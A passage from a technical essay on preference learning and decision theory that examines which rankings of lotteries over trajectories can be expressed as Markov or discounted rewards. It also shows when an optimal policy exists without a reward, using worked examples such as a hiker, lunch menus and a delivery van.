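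Edward McClennen also gives up the second premise in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), but for a different reason. His *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan at the outset and carries it out because it was the plan, even when they would choose differently if starting from that point. In the second of Allais's choices, such a person takes the risk as planned, even if they would have accepted a certain million offered without the earlier draw. Strotz had already objected that it is irrational to obey an old plan merely because it once looked best. A machine can be resolute simply by continuing to execute its policy, but the argument for resoluteness has to persuade the people the machine serves, who may by then want something else.

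In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978), David Kreps and Evan Porteus give up the third premise by allowing people to care about when they learn an outcome, even if it arrives on the same date either way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person receives a prize at date 2. At date 1, a guaranteed prize has value 1, no prize has value 0, and a coin not yet tossed has value 1/2. If the value at date 0 is the expected square of the value at date 1, tossing the coin by date 1 is worth 1/2 and tossing it later is worth only 1/4, so the person wants to know early. The person's preferences are still dynamically consistent, because a higher value at date 1 always means a higher value at date 0.

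These preferences don't explain the usual answers to Allais's choices when each lottery resolves at a single date, because Kreps and Porteus keep independence among lotteries that resolve at the same date. They are useful for separating dislike of risk from dislike of delay, which a discounted sum ties together. But according to *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026), standard models can't in general combine this separation with both time consistency and indifference to when risk resolves. A learner faces a difficulty like the one in Machina's example of the mother, because a trajectory may record when the news arrived but not the odds that the person was living with until then.

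## Which preferences can be written as rewards

Most systems that learn from comparisons give each step a reward and add the rewards up. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out that this design assumes a sum of rewards can represent the goal. Independence, derived from dynamic consistency in the last section, is necessary but not sufficient for such a representation.

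The assumption is a special case of the *reward hypothesis*. As the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated it in 2004, the hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the numerical rewards an agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

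### Utilities for whole trajectories

Suppose a person's ranking of lotteries is a total preorder that satisfies continuity and independence. According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, there is then a utility u(τ) for every trajectory such that

ℓ ≽ ℓ′ exactly when the expected utility of ℓ is at least that of ℓ′

The converse also holds, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

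The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best trajectory and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that any other trajectory is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and its utility is the chance of the best one in that gamble. Independence lets us replace every trajectory in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Each lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst trajectories, in which the chance of the best one equals the lottery's expected utility.

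Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply the theorem to the finite trajectories of a decision process, but point out that it treats each trajectory as a separate item, without accounting for the steps that trajectories share. A robot that chooses between two moves 20 times has more than a million possible sequences of moves, and the theorem allows any assignment of utilities to them.

A reward still exists in this case. Bowling and colleagues define the reward of a step x as the change in utility that it brings:

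r(x; h) = u(h·x) − u(h)

Here h is the history before the step, and h·x is the same history with the step added. Over a whole run the intermediate utilities cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the run. The reward hypothesis is therefore true under the four standard conditions alone if the reward may depend on the whole history, but a Markov reward requires further conditions. With a history-dependent reward, a learner would have to estimate a separate number for every history, and the agent would need to remember its whole past.

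### Memorylessness

The first condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add is *memorylessness*, which means that the past doesn't affect how a person ranks what may come next. For every history h that ends in state s, and all lotteries ℓ and ℓ′ that start in s,

h·ℓ ≽ h·ℓ′ exactly when ℓ ≽ ℓ′

The consumer who wants pasta on Tuesday only because they had pizza on Monday violates this condition, unless the state records Monday's meal.

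Memorylessness doesn't yet lead to a plain sum of rewards. It leads to

u(x·τ) = r(x) + μ(x) u(τ)

where stopping at once has utility 0. Each step has a reward r(x) and also a positive multiplier μ(x), which scales the utility of everything that follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision process with utilities of this form an *affine-reward MDP*.

The main step of the proof uses the uniqueness of utilities. By memorylessness, putting x in front of every lottery that starts where x ends doesn't change their ranking. So u(ℓ) and u(x·ℓ) are two expected utility functions for the same ranking of the lotteries ℓ, and they can differ only by a constant and a positive factor. The constant is r(x) and the factor is μ(x). (Pitis's proof about Alice and Bob relied on the same fact.)

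For example, a hiker stands in a car park near a mountain. A detour over a small hill leads to the foot of the mountain, where the hiker can stop or climb. The state is the hiker's position. Let stopping at the foot be worth 0 and the climb be worth 1. We can find the other utilities by looking for gambles that the hiker considers exactly as good:

- The detour alone is as good as a 50 per cent chance of the climb, with stopping as the alternative, so its utility is 0.5.
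- The detour followed by the climb is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the climb, so its utility is 0.8.

The reward of the detour is therefore 0.5, and from 0.8 = 0.5 + μ × 1 we get a multiplier of 0.3. Perhaps the multiplier is this low because the second view impresses the hiker less after the first. We can use these two numbers to predict other answers. If a walk along the lake at the foot of the mountain is worth 0.4, the detour followed by that walk should be worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. If the hiker gives a clearly different answer, their preferences violate one of the conditions.

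This hiker prefers the detour alone to nothing, but prefers the climb alone to doing both. Plain addition doesn't fit these preferences, because it would make doing both worth 1.5. The hiker would then find a guaranteed climb exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of doing both.

Multipliers also affect how clips are scored. Suppose one clip shows the detour and another shows a direct path to the foot of the mountain, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Both clips end in the same state, so under bootstrapped return the value of that state cancels, and the detour scores 0.5 higher. But a hiker who imagines the climb coming next values the detour at 0.8 and the direct path at 1, and so prefers the direct path. Pairing clips that end in the same state avoids the problem of unknown values only if rewards simply add up.

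### Additivity

*Additivity* is a stronger condition than memorylessness, because it allows us to change the past in one branch of a lottery while leaving the other branch alone. Let h and h′ be histories that end in the same state, and let ℓ and ℓ′ start there. For any lotteries m and n and any probability p, additivity requires that

p(h·ℓ) + (1 − p)m ≽ p(h·ℓ′) + (1 − p)n

holds exactly when it also holds with h′ in place of h on both sides.

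The utility is then a plain sum:

u(x·τ) = r(x) + u(τ)

To see why, consider a fair coin that decides between a trajectory τ and stopping at once. The person doesn't mind which side of the coin stands for which outcome. Additivity allows us to put x in front of the "heads" outcome in both versions of the toss, so the person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- Heads gives x followed by τ, and tails gives nothing.
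- Heads gives x alone, and tails gives τ alone.

Setting their expected utilities equal gives r(x) + μ(x)u(τ) = r(x) + u(τ), so μ(x) = 1 whenever τ is not worth exactly 0.

Someone with additive preferences therefore doesn't care whether good things come together or separately. The hiker prefers them separately, valuing a coin toss between one view and the other at 0.75, but a coin toss between both views and neither at only 0.4.

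Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They suggest checking one of its consequences, that the best choice for one part of a run doesn't depend on the other parts. Their setting still allows a constant discount, since a discount of 0.9 per step has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance that the run ends after each step.

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem assumes that a reward expresses the person's goal. For finite runs, additivity and the four standard conditions justify this assumption.

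### Path-obliviousness

In chess only the result matters, while in figure skating the whole performance does. For goals like winning at chess, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose *path-obliviousness*, which is stronger still. In one branch of each lottery, we may replace everything that happens and even the starting state, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. If every state is reachable from some initial state, the utility becomes a difference:

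u(τ) = φ(final state) − φ(first state)

The function φ is a *potential*. The proof considers two trajectories that share their first and final states. Path-obliviousness lets us swap them in a comparison, so if the first is at least as good as the second, the second is also at least as good as the first, and the person must be indifferent between them. All routes from the initial state to a state s therefore have the same utility, which we can use as φ(s). Path-obliviousness also implies additivity, so the utility of any other trajectory is the potential at its final state minus the potential at its first.

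The goal in the corridor isn't path-oblivious. Stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 and back lowers the total reward by 2, whereas the difference in potential between a state and itself is always 0.

| Condition added | Utility of step x followed by τ | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | One for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | r(x) + μ(x)u(τ) | Two for each kind of step |
| Additivity | r(x) + u(τ) | One for each kind of step |
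| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(first state) | One for each state |

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues cover much of the same ground with a single axiom that contains an adjustable number. To state it, they need a way to express that one preference is some multiple of another in strength, without mentioning utilities. Suppose the lead of ℓ over ℓ′ is α times the lead of m over n, which in utilities means

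u(ℓ) − u(ℓ′) = α [u(m) − u(n)]

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + α turns both sides into expected utilities of lotteries. The person must therefore be indifferent between two mixtures:

1/(1 + α) ℓ + α/(1 + α) n ∼ 1/(1 + α) ℓ′ + α/(1 + α) m

*Temporal γ-indifference* uses this to describe how much less the future matters after a step. The lead of x·ℓ over x·ℓ′ must be γ(x) times the lead of ℓ over ℓ′, for all lotteries:

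1/(1 + γ(x)) x·ℓ + γ(x)/(1 + γ(x)) ℓ′ ∼ 1/(1 + γ(x)) x·ℓ′ + γ(x)/(1 + γ(x)) ℓ

If γ(x) = 1, a fair coin decides between ℓ and ℓ′, and the person doesn't mind which of the two comes after x. The hiker's detour satisfies the axiom with γ = 0.3. When ℓ is the climb and ℓ′ is stopping, both mixtures are worth about 0.615.

If we take ℓ′ to be stopping at once and convert back to utilities, the axiom becomes u(x·ℓ) = r(x) + γ(x)u(ℓ). This has the same form as the formula for memoryless preferences, but γ(x) must lie between 0 and 1, while the multiplier μ(x) can be any positive number. For example, doubling the stakes in a card game makes everything afterwards matter twice as much, without changing which hands are better. If the state records only the cards, that step has a multiplier of 2, which temporal γ-indifference rules out.

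The ranges for γ also differ at the lower end. Bowling and colleagues allow γ(x) = 0, which suits a step that ends an episode, since nothing after it can matter. Memorylessness excludes γ(x) = 0 because the person would become indifferent between futures they would otherwise rank. Bowling and colleagues claim that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom for any non-negative γ, but their proof covers only positive γ. With γ = 1 for every step, their axiom is equivalent to additivity.

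They also give a procedure for finding the rewards and discounts. It sorts all single steps, and all steps taken twice in a row, from worst to best. For each of these, it then searches for the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is exactly as good. If a step is worth r and taking it twice is worth r + γr, these two values determine the discount γ, unless r is 0. A step with a reward of 0 is worth 0 however often it is repeated, so finding its discount requires following it with something else.

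Pitis had already derived discounts that depend on the state and action in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and argued that a single fixed discount can't capture every rational preference. The preferences there are over pairs of a state and a policy, not trajectories. A policy also specifies what the agent would do in states it never reaches, so one of Pitis's axioms makes that behavior irrelevant to the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count two axioms and one assumption that Pitis adds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and get an equivalent result by adding only memorylessness.

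These theorems allow the discount to vary from step to step, whereas ordinary algorithms use a constant one. As Subramani and colleagues observe, the theorems therefore establish a looser version of the reward hypothesis than many engineers have in mind.

### When the goal belongs to the designer

So far the agent could compute the reward from its own observations. In preference learning, the goal belongs to somebody else, who may see more than the agent does or less. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the axioms to histories of the designer's observations. The reward and the discount then depend on the designer's latest observation oᵢ, and the designer sends the agent rewards that already include the earlier discounts:

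rᵢ = γ(o₁) γ(o₂) … γ(oᵢ₋₁) r(oᵢ)

The agent only has to add up these rewards, but they may look inconsistent to it. Suppose a robot guides the hiker and knows only their position. It gets a reward of 0.3 for the climb after a detour and 1 otherwise, although the position and the action are the same in both cases. A reward that is Markov for the designer may therefore depend on the history for the agent.

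A designer can also use this difference to express goals that rewards could not otherwise express, by tracking something the agent's state leaves out. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding a *finite state machine*, a small memory that changes according to fixed rules as events occur. For the hiker's robot, one bit recording the detour is enough.

But their designer sends a reward at every step, while a preference learner gets only comparisons and must compute rewards from its own states. If the person's judgement depends on something missing from those states, such as whether the car has already been warned about a cyclist (Van Roy's example), no reward computed from them is correct.

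### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, it is enough to assign 1 to each action that the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. Difficulties arise when the goal also involves ranking other policies or treating several as equally good.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but may choose any of the four.

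Suppose a robot orders pizza or pasta on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the person wants a different dish each day, in either order. This case has the same structure as their main counterexample. The state is the day. Let pizza have rewards p₁ on Monday and p₂ on Tuesday, and let pasta have rewards q₁ and q₂.

| Monday, Tuesday | Acceptable? | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, pasta | Yes | p₁ + q₂ |
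| Pasta, pizza | Yes | q₁ + p₂ |
| Pizza, pizza | No | p₁ + p₂ |
| Pasta, pasta | No | q₁ + q₂ |

The two acceptable menus have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable menus can't both score higher than both of the others. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales Tuesday's rewards. Multipliers don't help either. Pasta has to be better than pizza on Tuesday if Monday's meal was pizza, but worse if it was pasta, so one of the multipliers would have to be negative.

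A preference learner would fail to learn this person's preferences. Suppose it compares each acceptable menu with each unacceptable one equally often, and the person always picks the acceptable menu. Under partial return, comparing "pizza, pasta" with "pizza, pizza" pushes the reward for pasta on Tuesday up, and comparing "pasta, pizza" with "pasta, pasta" pushes it down by the same amount. The comparisons cancel out for Monday's rewards too. The best fit therefore makes the two dishes equally good on both days and gives each menu a 50 per cent chance of being chosen in every comparison. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing at random, even with unlimited data. The learner can fit these preferences if Tuesday's state records what the person ate on Monday.

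Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies must score higher than unacceptable ones but needn't score the same as each other. A reward of 1 for pizza and 0 for pasta then expresses "anything but pasta twice". If the three acceptable menus had to score the same, pizza and pasta would need equal rewards, and pasta twice would score the same too. For the person who wants variety, no rewards for pizza and pasta meet even the weaker requirement.

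Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They checked each set with a linear program that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less similar. But real goals are not random sets of policies, so these failure rates are weak evidence about what people want.

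Another of their counterexamples seems harmless. The goal requires an agent to repeat an action that keeps it in the first of two states forever, and also specifies what it should do in the second. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state that neither visits. But such policies produce the same lottery, so the person has no reason to care which one the agent follows.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found further limits in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023). A *modal* goal concerns what the agent could do, for example always being able to return to the start. If the building is known, a reward can penalise entering its dead ends. But the same room may be a dead end in one building and a passage in another, so no single reward for entering rooms works in both.

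*Multi-objective* goals include maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another. Suppose a delivery van must have an expected safety score of at least 0, and should make as many deliveries as possible under that rule:

| Run | Deliveries | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1 |
| Steady | 2 | 0 |
| Slow | 1 | 1 |

The person prefers the steady run to the fast one because the fast one breaks the rule. If each is mixed with an equal chance of the slow run, the fast mixture has an expected score of 0 and 5.5 expected deliveries, while the steady mixture has only 1.5 expected deliveries, so the person prefers the fast mixture. This reversal violates even weak independence. The goal also violates continuity, because the slow run ranks between the other two, but any mixture of the steady and fast runs breaks the rule, however small the chance of the fast one. Bowling and colleagues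 make the same two points with a different example.

Another option is to keep several rewards separate. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the lunches, one reward could count pizzas and another pastas, with a minimum of 1 for each. But these minimums apply to expected rewards, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between ordering pizza twice and ordering pasta twice would also meet them, although it never provides any variety.

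Bowling and colleagues give an example of a risk-sensitive goal in which an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. The person scores a policy by its average total reward minus a penalty for the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it.

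Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal violates temporal γ-indifference and that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem, but this solves only part of it. A reward on the larger state can make the correct policy optimal, but it can't reproduce the person's ranking of lotteries, because the goal also violates independence. For example, with a variance penalty of 3, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. If each total is instead mixed with an equal chance of 0, the first option scores −2 and the second −0.25, so the order reverses.

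### Comparing other ways to specify a goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying a goal by which orderings of policies each can express in finite environments. For all 289 ordered pairs of these methods, they determine whether the first can express every ordering that the second can. They consider complete orderings because training often fails to find the best policy, so the specification must also rank the imperfect ones.

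Many of the 17 can express goals that others can't. *Linear temporal logic*, which describes goals by formulas such as "eventually reach the treasure", can express some goals that Markov rewards can't. Suppose a robot in the corridor goes right with some small probability at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Its chance of eventually reaching the treasure is 1 if that probability is above zero, however small, and drops to 0 when the probability is exactly zero. A discounted return would change smoothly instead. But a formula is either true or false of a run, so when nothing is random it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. A long-run average reward can, but it isn't affected by what happens only at the beginning.

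*Reward machines* combine rewards with a finite memory. They can express every preference that Markov rewards can, as well as others, such as the preference for two different lunches. Neither can express "eventually reach the treasure".

Arbitrary utilities for trajectories can express every goal in the three formalisms just described, but eight of the 17 formalisms compared are strictly more expressive. Subramani and colleagues prove that applying an arbitrary function to an ordinary discounted return is equally expressive. Their proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so the return identifies the whole trajectory. They acknowledge that real computers lack the precision for this, and they suspect that no general method can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently.

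No assignment of utilities to trajectories can express the goal of making an event at least 50 per cent likely while being indifferent to any further increase. Someone with this goal is indifferent between a 30 and a 40 per cent chance of the event. But mixing each equally with a 65 per cent chance gives 47.5 and 52.5 per cent, and the person now prefers the second because only it reaches the threshold.

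### Are the axioms or the goals at fault?

If only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of lotteries over them that can't be represented by expected utilities must violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder how much can be gained from more expressive formalisms. The gain seems to depend on the goal.

It is reasonable to want two different lunches, or to enjoy a second view less than the first. Both goals satisfy the four standard conditions. They lack a Markov reward only because the state leaves out something the person cares about, so the right response is to add it. Knowing what to add is hard, and recording the entire history would make learning impractical. One sign that something is missing is a reward model that fits badly on pairs where the raters agree. Random mistakes would make the raters disagree, so they are an unlikely explanation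 for the bad fit.

Penalizing variance, by contrast, can lead to choices that hardly anyone would defend on reflection. With a penalty of 3, the person would prefer an even chance of 0 or 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, although the second gamble is never worse and may be better. A utility that rises more and more slowly with the total also expresses caution, without violating independence, as long as the state includes the running total.

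Limits on an expected quantity are harder to judge. Bowling and colleagues consider a condition they call *sequential consistency*, which follows from independence. If one continuation of a history is better than another when that history is certain, it must also be better when the history is only one possibility among several. The van's goal violates this condition, because a fast run becomes acceptable only if the van might have made a slow run instead. Bowling and colleagues think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence.

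This is convincing for a single van, since the people on the road during a fast run gain nothing from a slow run that didn't happen. But the same rule may make sense for a large fleet. If half the vans drive fast and half drive slowly, the mix is scheduled rather than left to chance, and the fleet actually gets the average score. The designer should then treat the fleet's whole day as the outcome, not one van's run.

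Decades of psychological experiments have found that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving in pursuit of it, and that their theorem concerns only goals that someone can express rationally. This defends the theorem but does little to help preference learning, where the only evidence about the goal is behaviour.

Continuity is perhaps the easiest condition to doubt. Someone may refuse to accept any increase in the chance of an injury, however small, for any number of extra deliveries. Subramani and colleagues point out that some rankings like this, which put one concern strictly ahead of another, can't be represented by a single number. The person may still have a best policy, since defining one doesn't require a reward.

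## When an optimal policy exists, with or without a reward

To choose between two actions, an agent only needs to know which resulting lottery the person prefers, so it may be able to find a best policy from a ranking alone. However, *dynamic programming*, the standard method for sequential decisions, uses numbers. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023) describes its key idea as reducing a problem with many stages to one with two periods, by assigning a value to each state the agent might reach next. If the agent uses those values only to compare actions, a ranking might be enough.

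### Dynamic programming with rankings

In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974), L. G. Mitten replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave conditions under which working stage by stage still produces an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten imagined a dialogue in which a computer presents the alternatives at one stage and the decision maker picks the best before they move on to the next. M. J. Sobel extended this *ordinal dynamic programming* to processes that never end, and *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* generalises several of Sobel's results.

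These methods need a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that switching to a better continuation must never make the whole plan worse. The condition is easy to apply to the wrong objects. According to *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem*, an early procedure for planning a tour of several cities under uncertainty was flawed because it interpreted the condition myopically, though it remained useful as a rule of thumb.

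Judging a clip only by what happens inside it can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a trip must take at most 10 hours. For the first half, one road always takes 5 hours, while another takes 4 hours with probability 0.9 and 7 hours otherwise. Someone who considers only the first half, and wants to finish it within 5 hours, will pick the first road. But if the second half takes 5.5 hours, the first road always misses the deadline, while the second road meets it 90 per cent of the time.

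Ranking the rewards of single steps isn't enough to determine the best policy either. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, gives an example with a discount of 0.5 per step. A steady action earns a smaller reward and leaves the agent in the same state. A risky action earns a larger reward, but half the time the agent then has to spend a step earning nothing before it can choose again. If the three rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always taking the risky action is worth 3.2 and always taking the steady one is worth 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, the risky action is worth 16 and the steady one 18. The best policy changes even though the order of the rewards stays the same.

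### The Direct Preference Process

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup therefore start from a ranking of lotteries over complete runs. Their *Direct Preference Process* has four ingredients:

- a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions;
- a horizon T, which is the number of actions in every run;
- an environment, which gives the probability of each first observation and the probability P(o | h, a) of observing o after history h and action a;
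- a preference relation ≽ over lotteries on trajectories.

The environment may depend on the whole history, and there may be no reward that expresses the preferences. Colaço Carr and colleagues use a finite horizon because human raters can only rank runs with finitely many steps.

Mitten assumed a separate ranking of the remaining plans in each state, whereas here a single ranking applies after every history. To compare two policies after a history h, the person compares two lotteries in which every run begins with h. The comparison can depend on what has already happened, as when eating pizza on Monday affects the choice of lunch on Tuesday. Because neither lottery includes what might have happened instead, the probabilities of those alternatives can't affect the comparison.

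A policy is optimal if the person finds it at least as good as any other after every attainable history. A history is attainable if some policy, not necessarily the one being judged, could produce it. A corridor robot that starts in cell 1 and always goes right will never visit cell 0, but its policy is optimal only if the robot would also go right from cell 0. This requirement is useful because a real robot may slip or start somewhere unexpected.

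### Best from the start and best at every history

A policy can be best from the start without being best at every history. Colaço Carr and colleagues use this distinction to show that a total preorder alone doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

To make their example concrete, suppose a robot acts twice, and each time it can wait or press a button. A lamp is green at the start, and after each action it is green or red with equal probability. If a lottery's run is certain to begin with "wait, green", the person scores the lottery by the expected number of presses. Otherwise, the score is minus the expected number of presses. Since every lottery has a score, the ranking is a total preorder.

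| Policy | Score at the start | Score after "wait, green" |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then press only if the lamp is green | −0.5 | 1 |

At the start, no policy can make "wait, green" certain, so the robot should never press. Once "wait, green" has happened, it should press. Randomising doesn't help. If the robot presses with probability q after "wait, green" and never presses otherwise, it scores −q/2 at the start and q once "wait, green" has happened. The first score is highest at q = 0 and the second at q = 1, so no policy is optimal.

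These preferences violate weak independence. After "wait, green", the person prefers a press to another wait. If we mix each of those two runs equally with a run in which the lamp turns red and the robot only waits, the preference reverses, because the mixture with the press scores −0.5 and the one without it scores 0.

Nobody is likely to have these preferences, but more natural goals can also lack an optimal policy. The delivery van described earlier should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Suppose that half the time the depot assigns it the slow, extra-safe run, and otherwise it can choose between the fast run and the steady one. Before the assignment, planning to drive fast is best, because the possible slow run brings the expected score up to 0. If the slow run doesn't come up, driving fast would put the expected score below 0,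 so the van should drive steadily. This goal has no optimal policy because no plan is best both before and after the assignment.

A designer could have the van stick to whichever policy is best as judged at the start. This amounts to McClennen's resolute choice and shares its drawback, since the people the van serves may object when the time comes to follow the policy. Some total preorders have no best policy even at the start. For example, a player might want some chance of losing a game, to keep it exciting, but want that chance to be as small as possible. No policy is best for this player, because a zero chance removes the excitement and any positive chance could be improved by making it smaller.

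### Why weak independence is enough

The main theorem assumes that the person's ranking of lotteries over attainable trajectories is a total preorder with weak independence. Then:

1. Some deterministic policy is optimal.
2. A policy π is optimal if D_π(h) ≽ D_π(h·a) for every action a and every attainable history h that leaves a decision to make.

Here D_π(h·a) is the lottery that results from taking action a after h and then following π. The second part means that a policy is optimal if no single change of action would improve it.

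The proof needs a lemma about mixtures. If ℓᵢ ≽ ℓᵢ′ for each i from 1 to n, and the probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, then

p₁ℓ₁ + … + pₙℓₙ ≽ p₁ℓ₁′ + … + pₙℓₙ′

The proof starts from the right-hand side and replaces one lottery at a time with its better counterpart. At each replacement, the other components together serve as the third lottery in the definition of weak independence, so the mixture never gets worse. By transitivity, the last mixture is at least as good as the first.

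The theorem follows by *backward induction*, which starts from the end of the run:

1. After a history with one decision left, each action leads to a lottery over complete runs. There are finitely many actions and the person can compare any two of the lotteries, so one of them is at least as good as all the others. Let π take that action.
2. Now go back a step, to a history h, and assume that π is already best after every longer history. For each action a, the lottery D_π(h·a) is a mixture of the lotteries D_π(h·(a, o)), with weights P(o | h, a). Let π take an action a∗ that leads to the best of these mixtures.
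3. Compare π with any rival π′. After the next observation, switch from the rival's behaviour to that of π. Every continuation becomes at least as good as before, so by the lemma the whole lottery does too.
4. What remains is a mixture of the lotteries D_π(h·a), weighted by the rival's probabilities of taking each action. None of them is better than D_π(h·a∗), so by the lemma their mixture isn't either. Therefore π is at least as good as π′ after h.

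Repeating steps 2 to 4 back to the beginning gives a deterministic policy that is best after every history. The proof of the second part of the theorem is the same, except that the last step uses the assumption D_π(h) ≽ D_π(h·a∗) instead of choosing a∗.

This argument uses neither continuity nor the other half of independence, which would prevent a strict preference from turning into indifference. In the derivation of independence from dynamic consistency, weak independence was the half that corresponds to reasoning from later preferences to earlier ones. Backward induction runs in the same direction, since we establish what is best later and conclude that planning on it is best now.

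The theorem requires a person's preferences to be consistent only among runs that can happen in the given environment. In this respect it assumes less than the Alignment Theorem, which relies on comparisons of impossible clips.

Weak independence is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the treat, violates it. If a policy may randomise and a fair coin is her favourite way to decide, she still has an optimal policy, though not a deterministic one. When the environment and policy are both deterministic, a total preorder over trajectories is enough, because there are no mixtures to compare.

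### Bellman's equation as a special case

The usual test of optimality in reinforcement learning is the Bellman equation. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the equation follows from the same reasoning when a reward expresses the preferences.

In that case, D_π(h) ≽ D_π(h·a) means that following π after h has an expected return at least as high as taking a first and then following π. (Rewards received before h are the same on both sides, so they cancel.) But the expected return of π after h is itself an average over the actions that π might take. An average can be at least as high as every action's return only if it equals the highest of them. So

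V_π(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) [r(h, a, o) + V_π(h·(a, o))], with the sum over all o

where r(h, a, o) is the reward for the step. The optimal values of the corridor satisfy this equation. In cell 2, for example, the value is −2, the larger of −2 for going right and −4 for going left.

Any optimal policy also satisfies the equation, because changing one action and then following the original policy is itself a policy, and no policy can do better than an optimal one.

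### Two goals with an optimal policy but no reward

By the expected utility theorem, a total preorder that violates continuity or full independence can't come from the expected sum of any reward. But an optimal policy still exists if the preorder satisfies weak independence. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples.

**Unacceptable risk.** Let E be a set of trajectories that contain some disaster, and let ℓ(E) be the probability of disaster under lottery ℓ. The score of a lottery is

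- the expected value of u, if ℓ(E) = 0
- β exp(ℓ(E)), if ℓ(E) > 0

where u is a utility that exceeds the number β on every trajectory. The person is meant to prefer any safe lottery to any risky one, and to prefer a smaller risk to a larger one.

This works only if β is negative. With β = −1, a risk of 0.1 scores about −1.11 and a risk of 0.5 scores about −1.65, as intended. With β = 1, larger risks get higher scores, and weak independence can also fail. Suppose a safe run has a utility of 1.2, so it ranks above a lottery with a risk of 0.1, which scores 1.11. Mixing each equally with a certain disaster gives total risks of 0.5 and 0.55, with scores of 1.65 and 1.73, so the riskier mixture now ranks higher.

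Colaço Carr and colleagues require only that u exceed β, in both the preprint and the 2024 conference version. Their proof assumes that higher scores go with lower risk, and it gives the score of a risky mixture as −β exp(1 − α), whereas the definition gives β exp(1 − α). Perhaps an earlier definition had the minus sign. Adding the condition β < 0 repairs the example.

With β = −1, let a safe short route have a utility of 2 and a safe long route a utility of 1. The person prefers the short route. But if the van must first cross a bridge that has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, both plans score −1.11 and the person is indifferent between them, which violates full independence. Continuity fails too. A mixture of the short route and certain disaster scores 2 if the probability of disaster is zero and below −1 otherwise, so no mixture is exactly as good as the long route, which scores 1.

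Both plans are best from the start, but only the short route is optimal, because once the van has crossed the bridge the short route scores 2 and the long one scores 1. Backward induction finds the optimal plan because it chooses the route before considering the bridge.

The theorem guarantees a best policy for this goal, but not a stable one. If a route the designer believes is safe really has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, its score drops from 2 to just below −1, worse than any safe alternative. Hardly any real plan is free of risk, and if every plan carries some, then at the start the utility u never matters and the van should do whatever minimises the risk, even if that means staying in the garage.

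**Tie-breaking.** Here the person has two utilities, u₁ and u₂. They prefer the lottery with the higher expected value of u₁ and consult u₂ only in a tie. For example, the van should first minimise the expected number of injuries and then maximise deliveries:

| Plan | Expected injuries | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 0 | 8 |
| Worst | 0.01 | 12 |

This ranking satisfies full independence because mixing both lotteries with a third shrinks every difference between them by the same factor. It violates continuity because any mixture of the best and worst plans that gives the worst plan a positive probability has more expected injuries than the middle plan.

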